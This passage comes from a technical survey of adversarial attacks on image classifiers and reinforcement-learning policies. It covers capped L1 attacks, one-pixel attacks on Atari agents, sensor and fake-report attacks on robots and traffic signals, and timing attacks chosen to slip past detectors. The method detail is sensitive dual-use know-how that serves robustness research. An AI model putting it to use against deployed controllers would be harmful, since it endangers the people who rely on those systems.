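The 97% is partly a product of the selection rule, which guarantees at least 95%. The main finding is how tight the caps could be, which depends on how much loss one accepts. Requiring 99% of the original success raises the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255. Results also varied considerably across settings. Under a cap of 4/255, the success of APGD-L1 on an ImageNet network, ResNet-50, fell from 89% to 85%, while its effective support grew more than eightfold. SLIDE on two of the CIFAR networks needed a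 cap of 32/255, and its effective support grew by 31%.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it used less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that budget. The uncapped attacks also nearly always succeeded, but their perturbations had a very different shape.

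| Images and attack | Median peak, uncapped | Median peak, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.285 | 0.126 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 981 |

So the same total change can fool the same classifier with a much lower peak, which matters for any detector that uses the largest single residual. But the capped perturbations were still sparse by most standards. An effective support of 90 is 3% of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs, and in the median capped APGD-L1 perturbation, the 5% of inputs that changed most accounted for nearly 99% of the total change. On ImageNet, an effective support of 1,770 is about 1% of the inputs. The experiments show that L1 attacks can succeed without extreme changes to a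 few dozen pixels, but not that they work equally well when spread over the whole image.

Comparing success rates with and without a cap also assumes that the uncapped attack is as good as it can be. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect uncapped attack could never do worse than a capped one. Yet on the vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255, so the uncapped search evidently missed many perturbations. The study records the 4/255 result as 106% retention, but it is only 85% of the best rate found.

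The baseline is more reliable for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without a cap, AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, reached 98.5% success, compared with 96.2% for APGD-L1 and 95.7% for FMN-L1. Giving the two single attacks more computation raised their success by similar amounts with and without the cap, and they still retained about 96%.

### Clipping afterwards and optimising under the cap

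Running the ordinary attack and then clipping any change that exceeds the cap works much less well than enforcing the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, Shirian and colleagues found that clipped APGD-L1 perturbations succeeded on 47% of images, while APGD-L1 run under the cap throughout succeeded on 92%. For FMN-L1, the figures were 4% and 92%. FMN-L1 searches for perturbations that only just change the label, so almost any clipping is likely to undo them.

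In the earlier example with gradient (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1), the uncapped L1 attack moves only the first input, by 0.4, and gains 1.2. Clipping that change to a cap of 0.2 reduces the gain to 0.6 and leaves half the budget unused. An attacker who plans for the cap moves the first two inputs by 0.2 each and gains 0.8.

An iterative attack accounts for the cap by replacing its perturbation after every step with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, sets any that would go below zero to zero, and reduces any still above the cap to the cap. The amount subtracted is whatever brings the total after capping within budget. Suppose a step produces (0.5, 0.25, 0.05), with a budget of 0.3 and a cap of 0.2. Subtracting 0.15 gives (0.35, 0.1, 0), and the cap reduces this to (0.2, 0.1, 0), which uses the whole budget. The next gradient step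 starts from there and can change other inputs.

Enforcing the two limits one after the other leaves some of the budget unused. Subtracting 0.225 to meet the L1 budget first gives (0.275, 0.025, 0). The cap then reduces this to (0.2, 0.025, 0), a total change of only 0.225. For the limits on pixel values, Croce and Hein proved that the total change after this two-stage correction is never larger than after the exact one, and is smaller under mild conditions.

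In the linear example, the best capped attack loses a third of the uncapped gain, but the tested attacks lost only a few percent of their successes. These results are compatible because a label changes as soon as the gain passes a threshold, so an attack with budget to spare can use it less efficiently and still succeed. When the budget was doubled, the attack tolerated a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and the same cap in the other eight, which fits this explanation. A cap can therefore weaken an attack without changing its success rate much. The loss would show up at smaller budgets or on models that are harder to fool.

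### Models trained to resist attacks

Shirian and colleagues also tested APGD-L1 and SLIDE on four models trained on attacked images to make them robust. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, APGD-L1 kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255. On one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, both attacks needed a looser cap of 64/255. On two models trained against L-infinity attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success at every cap tested.

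A likely reason is that L-infinity training teaches a model to withstand small changes spread over many inputs, but leaves out large changes to a few inputs. A cap pushes the attacker towards the small, widespread changes that the model was trained to withstand.

SLIDE kept all its success on the ImageNet model at a cap of 4/255, which seems to contradict this but is weak evidence about what the model is sensitive to. Even without a cap, SLIDE succeeded on only 6% of the 731 images, or about 44, while APGD-L1 succeeded on 21%, so SLIDE missed most of the vulnerable images. Success rates were also low on the first two models, at 8% to 13%, so "97% of its success" is a share of a small number of successes.

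### An L1 penalty that shrank the changes without removing them

The capped experiments show that attackers can spread an L1 budget if they have to. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) reports that trying to keep the L1 norm small can fail to make a change sparse, even when the attacker wants it to be. Its attack targets a small neural network that predicts income from 12 census features, such as age and occupation. The attack uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a record into a short code and rebuild the record from it. The attacker alters the code rather than the features themselves, so that the rebuilt record fools the classifier while remaining realistic.

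Adding a penalty proportional to the L1 norm of the change in the features, intended to make the attack sparse, made the changes smaller but left the number of changed features about the same. At its strongest setting, the penalty cut the average L1 norm by 43%, from 4.45 to 2.55, while the average number of changed features fell only from 4.66 to 4.55. The attack's success rate fell from 51% to 29%.

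He and colleagues attribute this to a basic limitation of L1, which encourages small changes but doesn't require exact zeros. This is only a partial explanation, because L1 penalties routinely produce exact zeros in statistics, where the method can set each coefficient separately. Here one movement in the code alters several features at once, so the attack may have been unable to leave a feature unchanged. The other two remedies they tried gave results consistent with this. A smooth approximation to the L0 count left slightly more features changed at its strongest setting than with no penalty, and a search that undid changes one at a time helped in only one combination of dataset and model. The L1 results come from one dataset and one model, with a penalty rather than a strict budget.

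### What would have to be measured for policies

All these experiments attacked classifiers, whose output for each input is simply right or wrong. To test whether attacks on policies depend on large individual changes, researchers would have to fix an L1 budget per step, progressively lower the cap on the size of each individual change, and measure the return over whole episodes at each cap. The share of steps on which the action changed would also be useful, but it can't replace the return because some changed actions are harmless.

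An attacked agent soon reaches states it would not otherwise have visited, so two episodes under different caps end up containing different observations. Comparing peaks and effective support would require a second test on a fixed set of recorded observations, with the L1 norms matched as in the table above.

For policies with few inputs, the cap on each input may keep the total change below the L1 budget. The budget then has no effect, and the attack is an L-infinity attack. For example, if a robot has 20 sensors, the cap is 0.04 and the L1 budget is 1 (all in scaled units), an attacker can change the inputs by only 0.8 in total. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so even the tightest cap, 2/255, allows a total change of about 24, six times the L1 budget of 4.

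Researchers would also have to test robustly trained policies separately. If policies trained against L-infinity attacks behave like image models trained the same way, they will be most vulnerable to the large, concentrated changes that a cap rules out.

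## How much damage can a few changed inputs do to a policy?

In some tasks, changing very few inputs can ruin a policy's performance. In one Atari experiment, changing a single pixel on about 1% of frames cut an agent's average score from 224 to 13.7. In other tasks, a policy's performance drops little even when a whole sensor fails. The damage depends on how heavily the policy relies on the altered inputs, whether the change is large enough to alter the action, and how much a wrong action reduces the reward.

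### Task information in a few inputs

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a policy needs to know where the ball is and where it is heading to play well. The ball covers only a few pixels of the 84 by 84 image, so a good policy must react strongly to those pixels. An attacker who can change them can therefore mislead the policy about the ball's position and direction.

Even a small displacement can cause a large error, because the policy has to predict where the ball will go. Suppose the ball moved from row 40 in the previous image to row 42 in the latest one and is ten frames away from the paddle. It will arrive at row 62. If the attacker erases the ball from row 42 and draws it at row 43, it appears to be moving at three rows per frame, and a policy that extrapolates correctly will send the paddle to row 73. If the ball is one pixel in size, the attacker has moved the paddle's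 target by 11 rows by changing two inputs out of 28,224. One false image isn't enough, because the policy can correct its prediction from the next true one. The attacker has to keep altering images or wait until the ball is too close for the paddle to recover.

This mechanism is weaker when several inputs carry the same information. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated sensor failures by setting one sensor, or a group of them, to zero for two hours. In one version, the controller received only the largest reading from a group of lanes, so losing one lane's reading had little effect. Taking the maximum protects only against readings that are too low, so an attacker who made one lane report a long queue would still determine the maximum.

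### A small change in scores and a different action

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action can switch to a different action after a tiny change to its input, as the DQN did in the earlier braking example. The switch is easiest to trigger where it does the least harm, because an accurate policy scores the right action well above the others when the choice matters most. A policy with continuous actions doesn't switch between separate actions, so if a change to the input shifts a motor's torque from 5.00 to 5.03, the robot moves almost exactly as before.

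The change in an agent's behaviour and its loss of reward can be only loosely related. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent controlling a simulated walking figure and measured how far each attack shifted the agent's action probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing shifts. The attack with the largest shift, 1.35, reduced the reward by 17%. Their own attack, with a shift of 1.13, reduced it by 26%, but a variant with a shift of 1.05 reduced it by only 5%.

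The damage also depends on which wrong action the policy takes. In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun (2022) point out that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely, so they designed their attack to make the policy choose the worst action. The attack also penalises the L1 norm of the perturbation, and they present images of the perturbations as evidence that they are sparse and targeted.

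### Errors that grow after a wrong action

A wrong action changes the states that follow it, so the damage can continue after the attacker has stopped. Suppose a mistake tilts a walking robot by 1 degree. If the tilt grows by 10% at every step, it reaches about 11 degrees after 25 steps, so one well-timed mistake may be enough to make the robot fall. If the robot's balance instead reduces the tilt by 10% at every step, only 0.07 degrees remain after 25 steps, and an attacker would have to keep disturbing the robot. The policy may also act badly in the states it reaches after a mistake, because it seldom encountered them in training.

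A few changed inputs do the most damage when the attacker can choose when to make the changes, because many tasks contain long stretches in which a mistake hardly affects the return. When the ball in Pong is far from the agent's paddle, the agent can usually move the wrong way for a few frames and still get back into position in time. If only five steps in a hundred matter, an attacker who picks one step at random has a 5% chance of hitting one that matters.

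### The first Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy). They trained five policies for each game and algorithm, starting from different random weights, and kept up to three of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy that met their standard. They compared L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks at several budgets, averaging the score over ten runs of each policy.

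Every combination was vulnerable. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. The L1 attack did more damage than the others at a given ε partly because of the budget matching described earlier, but Huang and colleagues write that the attack could sharply reduce performance by changing only a few pixels by large amounts.

In one Pong example, the L1 attack draws a false ball below the real one. The DQN policy would have chosen a good action from the original image, but the false ball makes it miss and lose the point. This fits the idea that a few pixels carry most of the information the policy needs. However, an L-infinity attack also made a Pong policy miss the ball by changing the whole image very slightly, so drawing a false ball is not the only way to make such a policy fail.

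DQN policies were more vulnerable than A3C and TRPO policies, especially to L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the policies used the same network design, so the difference must come from how the algorithms train or use the network. One possible reason is that a DQN always takes the highest-scoring action, while A3C and TRPO policies sample actions from a probability distribution. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

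They also tested attacks computed on one policy and applied to another. These generally did less damage than direct attacks, and less still if a different algorithm had trained the second policy. But for most combinations of game and algorithm, the L1 attack worked nearly as well across algorithms as it did with full access to the target. This is likely because a false ball would mislead any policy that has learned to follow the ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on one network's weights. If so, keeping a policy's weights secret offers little protection against sparse attacks of this kind.

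Huang and colleagues recommend the L1 attack when the change need not be imperceptible. A person looking at the image would easily see a white pixel on a black background, but an automated controller may receive images that no one looks at.

### One pixel on a few frames

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) limited the number of changed pixels directly, which avoids having to match budgets in different norms. They varied this number from one to ten, and also varied how many frames the attacker altered. The attacker could query the policy for its action probabilities but did not know its weights. Each changed pixel could take any value in the valid range, so it could go from black to white.

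Qu and colleagues ran experiments on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. For each game, they used policies that other researchers had trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. The last two algorithms train a policy alongside an estimate of the expected return. The main results are averages over 30 runs.

To choose frames, the attacker measured how uncertain the policy was about its action, using the normalised entropy of the action probabilities:

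> uncertainty = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_m log p_m) / log m

Here p₁ to p_m are the probabilities of the m available actions. The uncertainty is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the policy strongly favours one. For four actions with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 0.12. The attacker altered a frame only if the policy's uncertainty was below a chosen threshold, assuming that a policy is most confident when its choice matters most. In Pong, the uncertainty was low when the ball was near the paddle and close to 1 when it was far away, which supports the assumption for that game.

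The first experiment varied the number of changed pixels and set the threshold to the average uncertainty over all frames. Changing more pixels generally did more damage, and in most games changing four or fewer made the policies fail almost completely. In Breakout, changing one pixel, about 0.01% of one of the four images in the observation, cut the average score by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN policy's score from 10,000 to 0.

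The policy that scored higher without an attack was not always more robust. In Space Invaders, the A2C policy scored higher than the DQN policy when no pixels were altered, but its score fell faster as the number of altered pixels increased.

The second experiment fixed the number of pixels at four and varied the threshold. In Breakout, the scores of the PPO, A2C and ACKTR policies fell to zero once the threshold exceeded 0.3. At thresholds below 0.2, the attack altered fewer than 50 frames. In Qbert, no policy scored more than 2,000 once the threshold exceeded 0.6, although the PPO policy scored about 14,000 without an attack.

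DQN can't be compared fairly with the other algorithms at the same threshold. A DQN produces Q-values, which Qu and colleagues converted into probabilities to calculate the uncertainty. In the earlier driving example, Q-values of 2.1 and 2.0 would become probabilities of about 52% and 48%, so the uncertainty would be almost 1 even though the DQN always chooses to brake. A given threshold can therefore select far fewer frames for a DQN, which Qu and colleagues suggest is why the DQN scores for Pong and Seaquest stayed stable until the threshold was close to 1.

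The most extreme result came from an attack that limited both the pixels and the frames it changed. In Breakout, changing one pixel on an average of six frames, about 1% of the average 535-frame game, reduced the DQN policy's score by 94%, from 224 to 13.7. The PPO policy's score also fell considerably when the attacker changed one pixel on 27 frames.

Breakout is unusually well suited to such an attack. The player has five lives and loses one each time the ball gets past the paddle, so five or six well-timed mistakes can end the game. Qu and colleagues found that games became shorter as the attacker altered more frames. Six mistakes would do much less harm in a task where the agent could recover from each one.

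The attacker also needed substantial access. It had to see the policy's action probabilities, and it could make up to 400 queries to find a change for one frame. Information from earlier frames reduced the number of queries needed. Sometimes the change that worked on one attacked frame also worked on the next without further search.

Qu and colleagues describe these attacks as practically imperceptible and less likely to be detected, but they did not test them on human observers or a detector. They also did not report how much damage changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels would do. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the damage comes from choosing the right pixel and how much from these networks' sensitivity to any isolated bright dot.

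Both sets of Atari results come from a small convolutional network designed in 2013, whose only memory is the four images in its current observation. The results show that policies can be this fragile, but not how common the problem is among larger or more recent agents.

### Attacks that favour the most important inputs

A robot policy that observes joint angles and speeds has tens of inputs rather than thousands, and most of them contain useful information. Zhang, Duan and colleagues also attacked policies for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, in the study where a four-wheeled robot ran into hazards. Each policy received 34 inputs, including the robot's height, orientation, joint angles and velocities. The attacker had full access to the policy.

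The STAR attack trains a second network to label each input as critical or redundant. The attacker moves the critical inputs by βε and the redundant ones by (1 − β)ε, where ε is the L-infinity budget and β is between 0 and 1. Other attacks in the comparison, such as FGSM and its many-step version PGD, did not select inputs this way. The table gives the fall in average reward per step over 20 episodes.

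| Attack | Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | ANYmal, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| FGSM | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps (the strongest alternative) | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

STAR mostly perturbed inputs describing the body's orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that may follow the robot's stride. Under attack, ANYmal went from falling about once every 4,000 control steps (40 seconds) to once every 134 (1.3 seconds). Aliengo was less stable even without an attack, falling about once every 216 steps (just over two seconds).

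These attacks change critical inputs the most, but they aren't sparse because they change every input. Suppose β is 0.75 and ten of the 34 inputs are critical. The attacker moves those ten by 0.75ε each and the other 24 by 0.25ε each. The effective support is about 26 inputs, which is most of the observation. The total change is 13.5ε, compared with 34ε for FGSM. An attacker could therefore do more damage than FGSM with less total change by putting more of it on the critical inputs.

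The experiments do not show how much of STAR's advantage comes from selecting inputs, because STAR also learns which perturbations reduce the reward over a whole episode, whereas the other attacks mostly aim to change the current action. A fair test would be to train the same attack with and without the mask. STAR's lead over the strongest alternative, DI²-FGSM, was also modest on Aliengo. The average reward per step was 0.62 under STAR and 0.67 under DI²-FGSM, and each figure varied by about 0.08 between episodes.

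Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, use the same kind of mask but adjust β automatically. They compare the average gradient of the critical inputs, G, with that of the redundant ones, H:

> β = σ(G / (G + H)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

G / (G + H) is never greater than 1, so β never exceeds σ(1), which is about 0.73. The attacker therefore always moves the redundant inputs at least 37% as far as the critical ones. The paper instead describes β as approaching 1 when the critical inputs dominate, which would leave the redundant inputs almost unchanged. The method's reported success is evidence for weighting a dense perturbation, but it gives little indication of what an attacker limited to two or three inputs could do.

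All these robot policies were small networks of two or three layers. They are more recent than the Atari networks, but results on them do not show how a large policy would behave.

### Agents with memory

World-model agents learn a model of how their environment changes and use it to choose actions. Many of them, including the widely used DreamerV3, carry an internal state from one step to the next. This memory could make a few changed inputs less harmful, because the agent can combine an altered image with what it has already observed. It could also make them more harmful if the error stays in the internal state after the images return to normal.

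Wang and colleagues found signs of the first effect in DreamerV3. They argue that its internal state dilutes changes that vary sharply from frame to frame, so the effect of an attack that treats each frame separately does not build up easily. On the walking task, an attack that optimised all 12,288 inputs separately at each frame reduced the reward by 13%. Their method kept successive changes more consistent and reduced the reward by 26%, from 952 to 704.

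In Pong, the same method reduced the agent's score from 21 to 3. Four of the five competing attacks reduced it by less than 25%, even though they could change each input by up to 24/255 of its range. That limit is about 94 times the ε of 0.001 that often halved scores in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough, partly because Wang and colleagues began their attacks only after 200 of the 1,000 steps, but it suggests that newer agents may be harder to disrupt than results from the 2013 network imply.

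Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful perturbations lay mostly within a small set of directions, and they built their attack from just 32 of them. A random set of 32 directions reduced the reward on the walking task by only 7%, so the choice of directions matters a great deal. A perturbation along a single direction can still change every pixel, as brightening the whole image uniformly does, and their attack was dense in this sense.

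*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated robot and control tasks. Attacks aimed at an agent's internal state or its estimate of future reward could do as much damage as attacks aimed at its actions. Perturbations were especially harmful when they came early in an episode or were frequent, as one would expect if errors grow over time. These attacks were also dense, with an L-infinity limit on the change to each pixel. Neither study tests whether changing one pixel could defeat a world-model agent.

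Memory can help when an input disappears. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested a group of agents that used several kinds of sensor, and set one agent's audio input to zero on half of the steps. The full system's success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. The paper's explanation is that the system's internal state preserved an estimate of the situation until the sound returned. A variant that combined the sensor inputs more simply had a success rate of only 30.9%, which suggests that the way an agent combines its sensors matters as well as its memory. However, the test removed the sound at random, while an attacker could choose when to remove it or supply a misleading sound instead.

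### One sensor among tens

Several studies of control tasks with tens of inputs alter one sensor or a small group, but many simulate faults rather than attacks. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) tested simulated walking and running robots trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), a common algorithm for continuous control. The faults included a single sensor always reading zero or stuck at five, a value chosen to be unusually large. The ordinary SAC policies' performance deteriorated rapidly.

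The ordinary policies had come to depend on the faulty sensor, even though the task did not require it. A policy trained with random noise on that sensor learned to ignore it and coped much better with the fault, and a simple controller that used no sensor readings could also make the robots walk. An input can therefore be a weak point even if it carries little useful information, and an engineer who protected only the sensors that matter for the task would miss it.

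Policies also depend on some sensors much more than others. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trained controllers for the shape of a plasma, the hot gas inside a fusion device, using about 114 sensors, with a random share of them missing during training. When that share was 50% or 70%, keeping the sensors with the largest gradients always gave better control than keeping the same number at random. These controllers performed best with some of the least important sensors switched off. An attacker who knew the gradients could presumably use the same ranking to choose which sensors to corrupt, though the experiments only removed sensors and did not falsify their readings.

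A policy can tolerate errors in some sensors. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (2024) starts from the observation that some sensor failures reduce the return too little to justify the cost of a backup. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018) found that a vehicle controller with several sources of information could compensate when an attacker falsified only the beacon signals. When the attacker could falsify every source, the controller could no longer correct its estimates.

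An attacker with complete control of a sensor could do at least as much damage as a fault test on that sensor shows, since the attacker could imitate the fault. The test is less informative about an attacker with a small budget, who might be unable to move a reading from its normal value to zero or five. But real attackers can sometimes make large changes. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on drone sensors, such as false GPS signals, and reports that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning are ineffective against them.

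A recent attack on traffic control changed a small part of the observation. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) tested a PPO controller at a simulated junction. The attacker reported nonexistent vehicles on one of the roads leading to the junction. With up to twenty false vehicles, the average waiting time rose from 5.3 to 27.2 seconds.

The attacker saw only the reports from that one road and used them to train an imitation of the controller. The imitation chose the same action as the real controller 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on reports from every road. But attacks based on the two imitations produced average waits within about 1.5 seconds of each other, so hiding most of the observation from the attacker gave the controller almost no protection.

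The policy in this detailed test was among the more susceptible of those examined, but others shared the weakness. Even under attack, it kept drivers' average wait below the 38.9 seconds of a controller with fixed signal timings, which false reports could not affect.

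## What changes when an attack is also sparse in time or in the training data?

An attacker can change few inputs, act on few time steps, or do both. Qu and colleagues did both when they changed one pixel on about six of 535 Breakout frames. An attacker who acts rarely can still do nearly as much damage if the chosen moments matter. Acting rarely also makes the attack nearly undetectable if the detector averages over an episode, but not if it scores every frame. Attackers who tamper with training data can also succeed with very few changes, though the defender may then have time to examine the whole dataset.

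### A budget over time steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a limit on the number of attacked steps to the attacker's problem. In an episode of L steps, the policy receives

> oₜ + bₜδₜ, where each bₜ is 0 or 1 and b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

The attacker chooses the switches bₜ as well as the perturbations δₜ. Γ is an L0 count over time and doesn't limit how many inputs change at an attacked step. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, and the attacker can't judge each step separately because every action changes the observations that follow.

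As the earlier Pong example showed, a wrong action does more damage at some steps than at others. An action's loss is the expected return the agent gives up by taking that action once and then going back to its normal policy. By the performance difference lemma, an attack lowers expected return by the expected discounted sum of these losses over the attacked episode. Steps where the agent follows its normal policy add nothing to this sum on average.

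Suppose a wrong action lowers the agent's return by 1 at five critical steps of a 100-step episode and by 0.01 at each of the other 95, ignoring discounting. Attacking every step lowers the return by 5.95. Attacking only the five critical steps lowers it by 5, which is 84% of the damage from 5% of the steps. Attacking five steps picked at random would lower it by about 0.3 on average.

This example treats the harm from a mistake at each step as fixed, but an attack also changes which states the agent reaches. A series of minor mistakes might steer a car into a situation where the next mistake does serious harm. An attacker who looked only for steps where a single mistake does serious harm would miss that plan.

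### Timed attacks on Atari agents

Lin and colleagues used the policy's action probabilities to estimate how much each step mattered. When the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities exceeded a threshold, they altered the image to make the agent choose its least likely action. In Pong, such an attack made the agent miss when the ball was close to the paddle but did not affect the score when the ball was far away.

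The experiments used DQN and A3C agents on Pong, Seaquest, Qbert, Ms. Pac-Man and Chopper Command, and varied the threshold to see how often the attack was needed. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. The attack was sparse only in time, since it could alter every pixel in the image, each by at most about 0.007 of its range.

A strong preference is an imperfect sign that a step matters, because a well-trained policy can be almost certain about an action that is only slightly better than the alternatives. For a DQN, the measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the earlier driving example, with Q-values of 2.1 and 2.0, the measure is about 0.05. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten, the Q-values would be 21 and 20 and the measure would be 0.46, even though the game and the best actions would not change.

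Attackers can choose far fewer steps to attack if they predict the consequences first. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares the damage from possible attacks using a model that forecasts future states and the agent's actions. This method needed one attacked step in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and two in Pong and Breakout. The paper's second method, which trains an attacking agent to find the critical moments, needed fewer than five in four simulated robot tasks.

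The number of steps an attacker must alter depends on the attacker's goal. Altering two steps in Breakout is more likely to make the player lose one of five lives than the whole game, so this result isn't directly comparable with Qu and colleagues' six frames. In driving, *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) gives crossing a junction as a typical critical moment. It also notes that earlier attacks with a limited number of interventions caused collisions at about the same rate as attacks that intervened much more often.

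Results for timed attacks are less consistent in a newer comparison. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests Lin and colleagues' method and a constant FGSM attack on four Breakout policies. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbations on a substitute policy. The table gives scores averaged over ten runs, and lower scores mean more damage.

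| Policy | No attack | Constant, white-box | Timed, white-box | Constant, black-box | Timed, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 58 | 118 | 68 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 55 | 120 | 68 |
| TRPO | 413–416 | 35 | 58 | 128 | 70 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 44 | 130 | 69 |

The timed attack did slightly less damage than the constant one with full access, but considerably more in the black-box setting. He and colleagues attribute the full-access result to the difficulty of locating critical states. The best possible constant attack can't be weaker than a timed one, because an attacker who can act at every step can also choose to skip some. The black-box scores therefore show that FGSM was far from the best constant attack, not that acting less often does more harm. The two methods, in their original forms, also compute perturbations differently, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

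Timing the attack did not help much against policies trained to resist attacks. Four Pong policies trained on attacked observations scored 15.1 to 20.1 under the timed attack, compared with 17.9 to 21.0 without an attack.

### Intermittent attacks on agents with memory

In the ARB4WM experiments, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the four Dreamer-type agents on only some frames, to see whether memory prolongs the damage or helps the agents recover. The table shows results for four simulated control tasks, averaged here over the agents. The robustness score, which has a maximum of 1, is the average task performance over budgets from 0 to 0.12. The optimised attack is designed to make the agent's inference from the current image conflict with its internal model's prediction.

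| Frames attacked | Optimised attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| First half of the episode | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Every second frame | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The damage falls much faster than the number of attacked frames. Against a rough baseline of 0.96, attacking every frame lowers the score by about 0.41, while attacking every fourth lowers it by about 0.02. If damage were proportional to the number of frames, attacking every fourth would lower the score by about 0.10. A stronger attack, aimed at the agent's estimate of future reward, followed the same pattern. Two of the agents scored 0.44 and 0.40 when it altered every frame, but both scored 0.89 when it altered every fourth.

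Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean images bring the agent's internal state back towards the truth if they arrive often enough. The results fit that explanation, but the physical system could also be recovering. A robot without any memory can correct a small tilt between two attacked frames, and the experiments included no memoryless agent for comparison. Attacking the first half of an episode did more harm, but that could also be because an early mistake leaves more of the episode in which to lose reward.

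Zhang and colleagues attacked every fourth frame, the same 25% share with which Lin and colleagues matched the effect of a constant attack. The two studies differ in their agents, tasks and choice of frames. Zhang and colleagues attacked at fixed intervals, whether or not the moment mattered. Their results show that world-model agents can withstand regular, infrequent disturbances, but not how these agents would handle a few well-chosen ones.

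### Perturbations that build on earlier ones

Some attacks exploit the link between time steps without being sparse in time. Lin and colleagues' second method is designed to lure an agent into a chosen state. It plans a sequence of actions using a model that predicts future images, then alters each observation so that the agent takes the next action in the plan. In three of the five games, the agent reached the target more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. The method did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict.

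AAT, He and colleagues' own attack, computes each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations. It acts at every step, within an L2 limit. On the Breakout DQN, it cut the score to 6.6 with full access and 28.3 without, well below the scores under either attack in the earlier table. The attack was stronger when the network tracked several time scales at once, which is some evidence that the history helps.

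But the attack relies heavily on having examples of effective attacks to learn from. It reduced a Seaquest DQN's score from 2,385 to 360 when He and colleagues trained it on recordings of attacks that had cut the score by more than 80%, but the score stayed at 2,326 when they used recordings of weak, random attacks.

There is weaker evidence that coordinating an attack over time makes it harder to notice. Wang and colleagues cite studies of video in which coordinated perturbations were more effective and less perceptible than independent ones, but none of those perturbations targeted policies. After running two detectors on 1,000 altered observations from each attack, He and colleagues concluded that their own attack evaded both. Both detectors score individual observations, so the test doesn't show whether a detector that follows the sequence would also miss the attack.

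### What rarity does to a detector

Lin and colleagues argue that attacking every step makes detection more likely, but they didn't test a detector. Their argument holds for spot checks. If an operator inspects a random 1% of frames, the chance of seeing at least one attacked frame is about 6% when six frames are attacked and over 99% when 535 are. An automatic detector can score every frame, so its success depends on how it combines the scores.

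Suppose that clean frames have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that the scores of different frames are independent, and that an attack raises a frame's score by s. Attacking k of n frames raises the episode mean by ks/n. The mean of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so in units of its own standard deviation the mean moves by

> (ks/n) / (1/√n) = ks/√n

For six of 535 frames, this is 6s/23.1, or about 0.26s. On a single attacked frame, the score moves by the full s.

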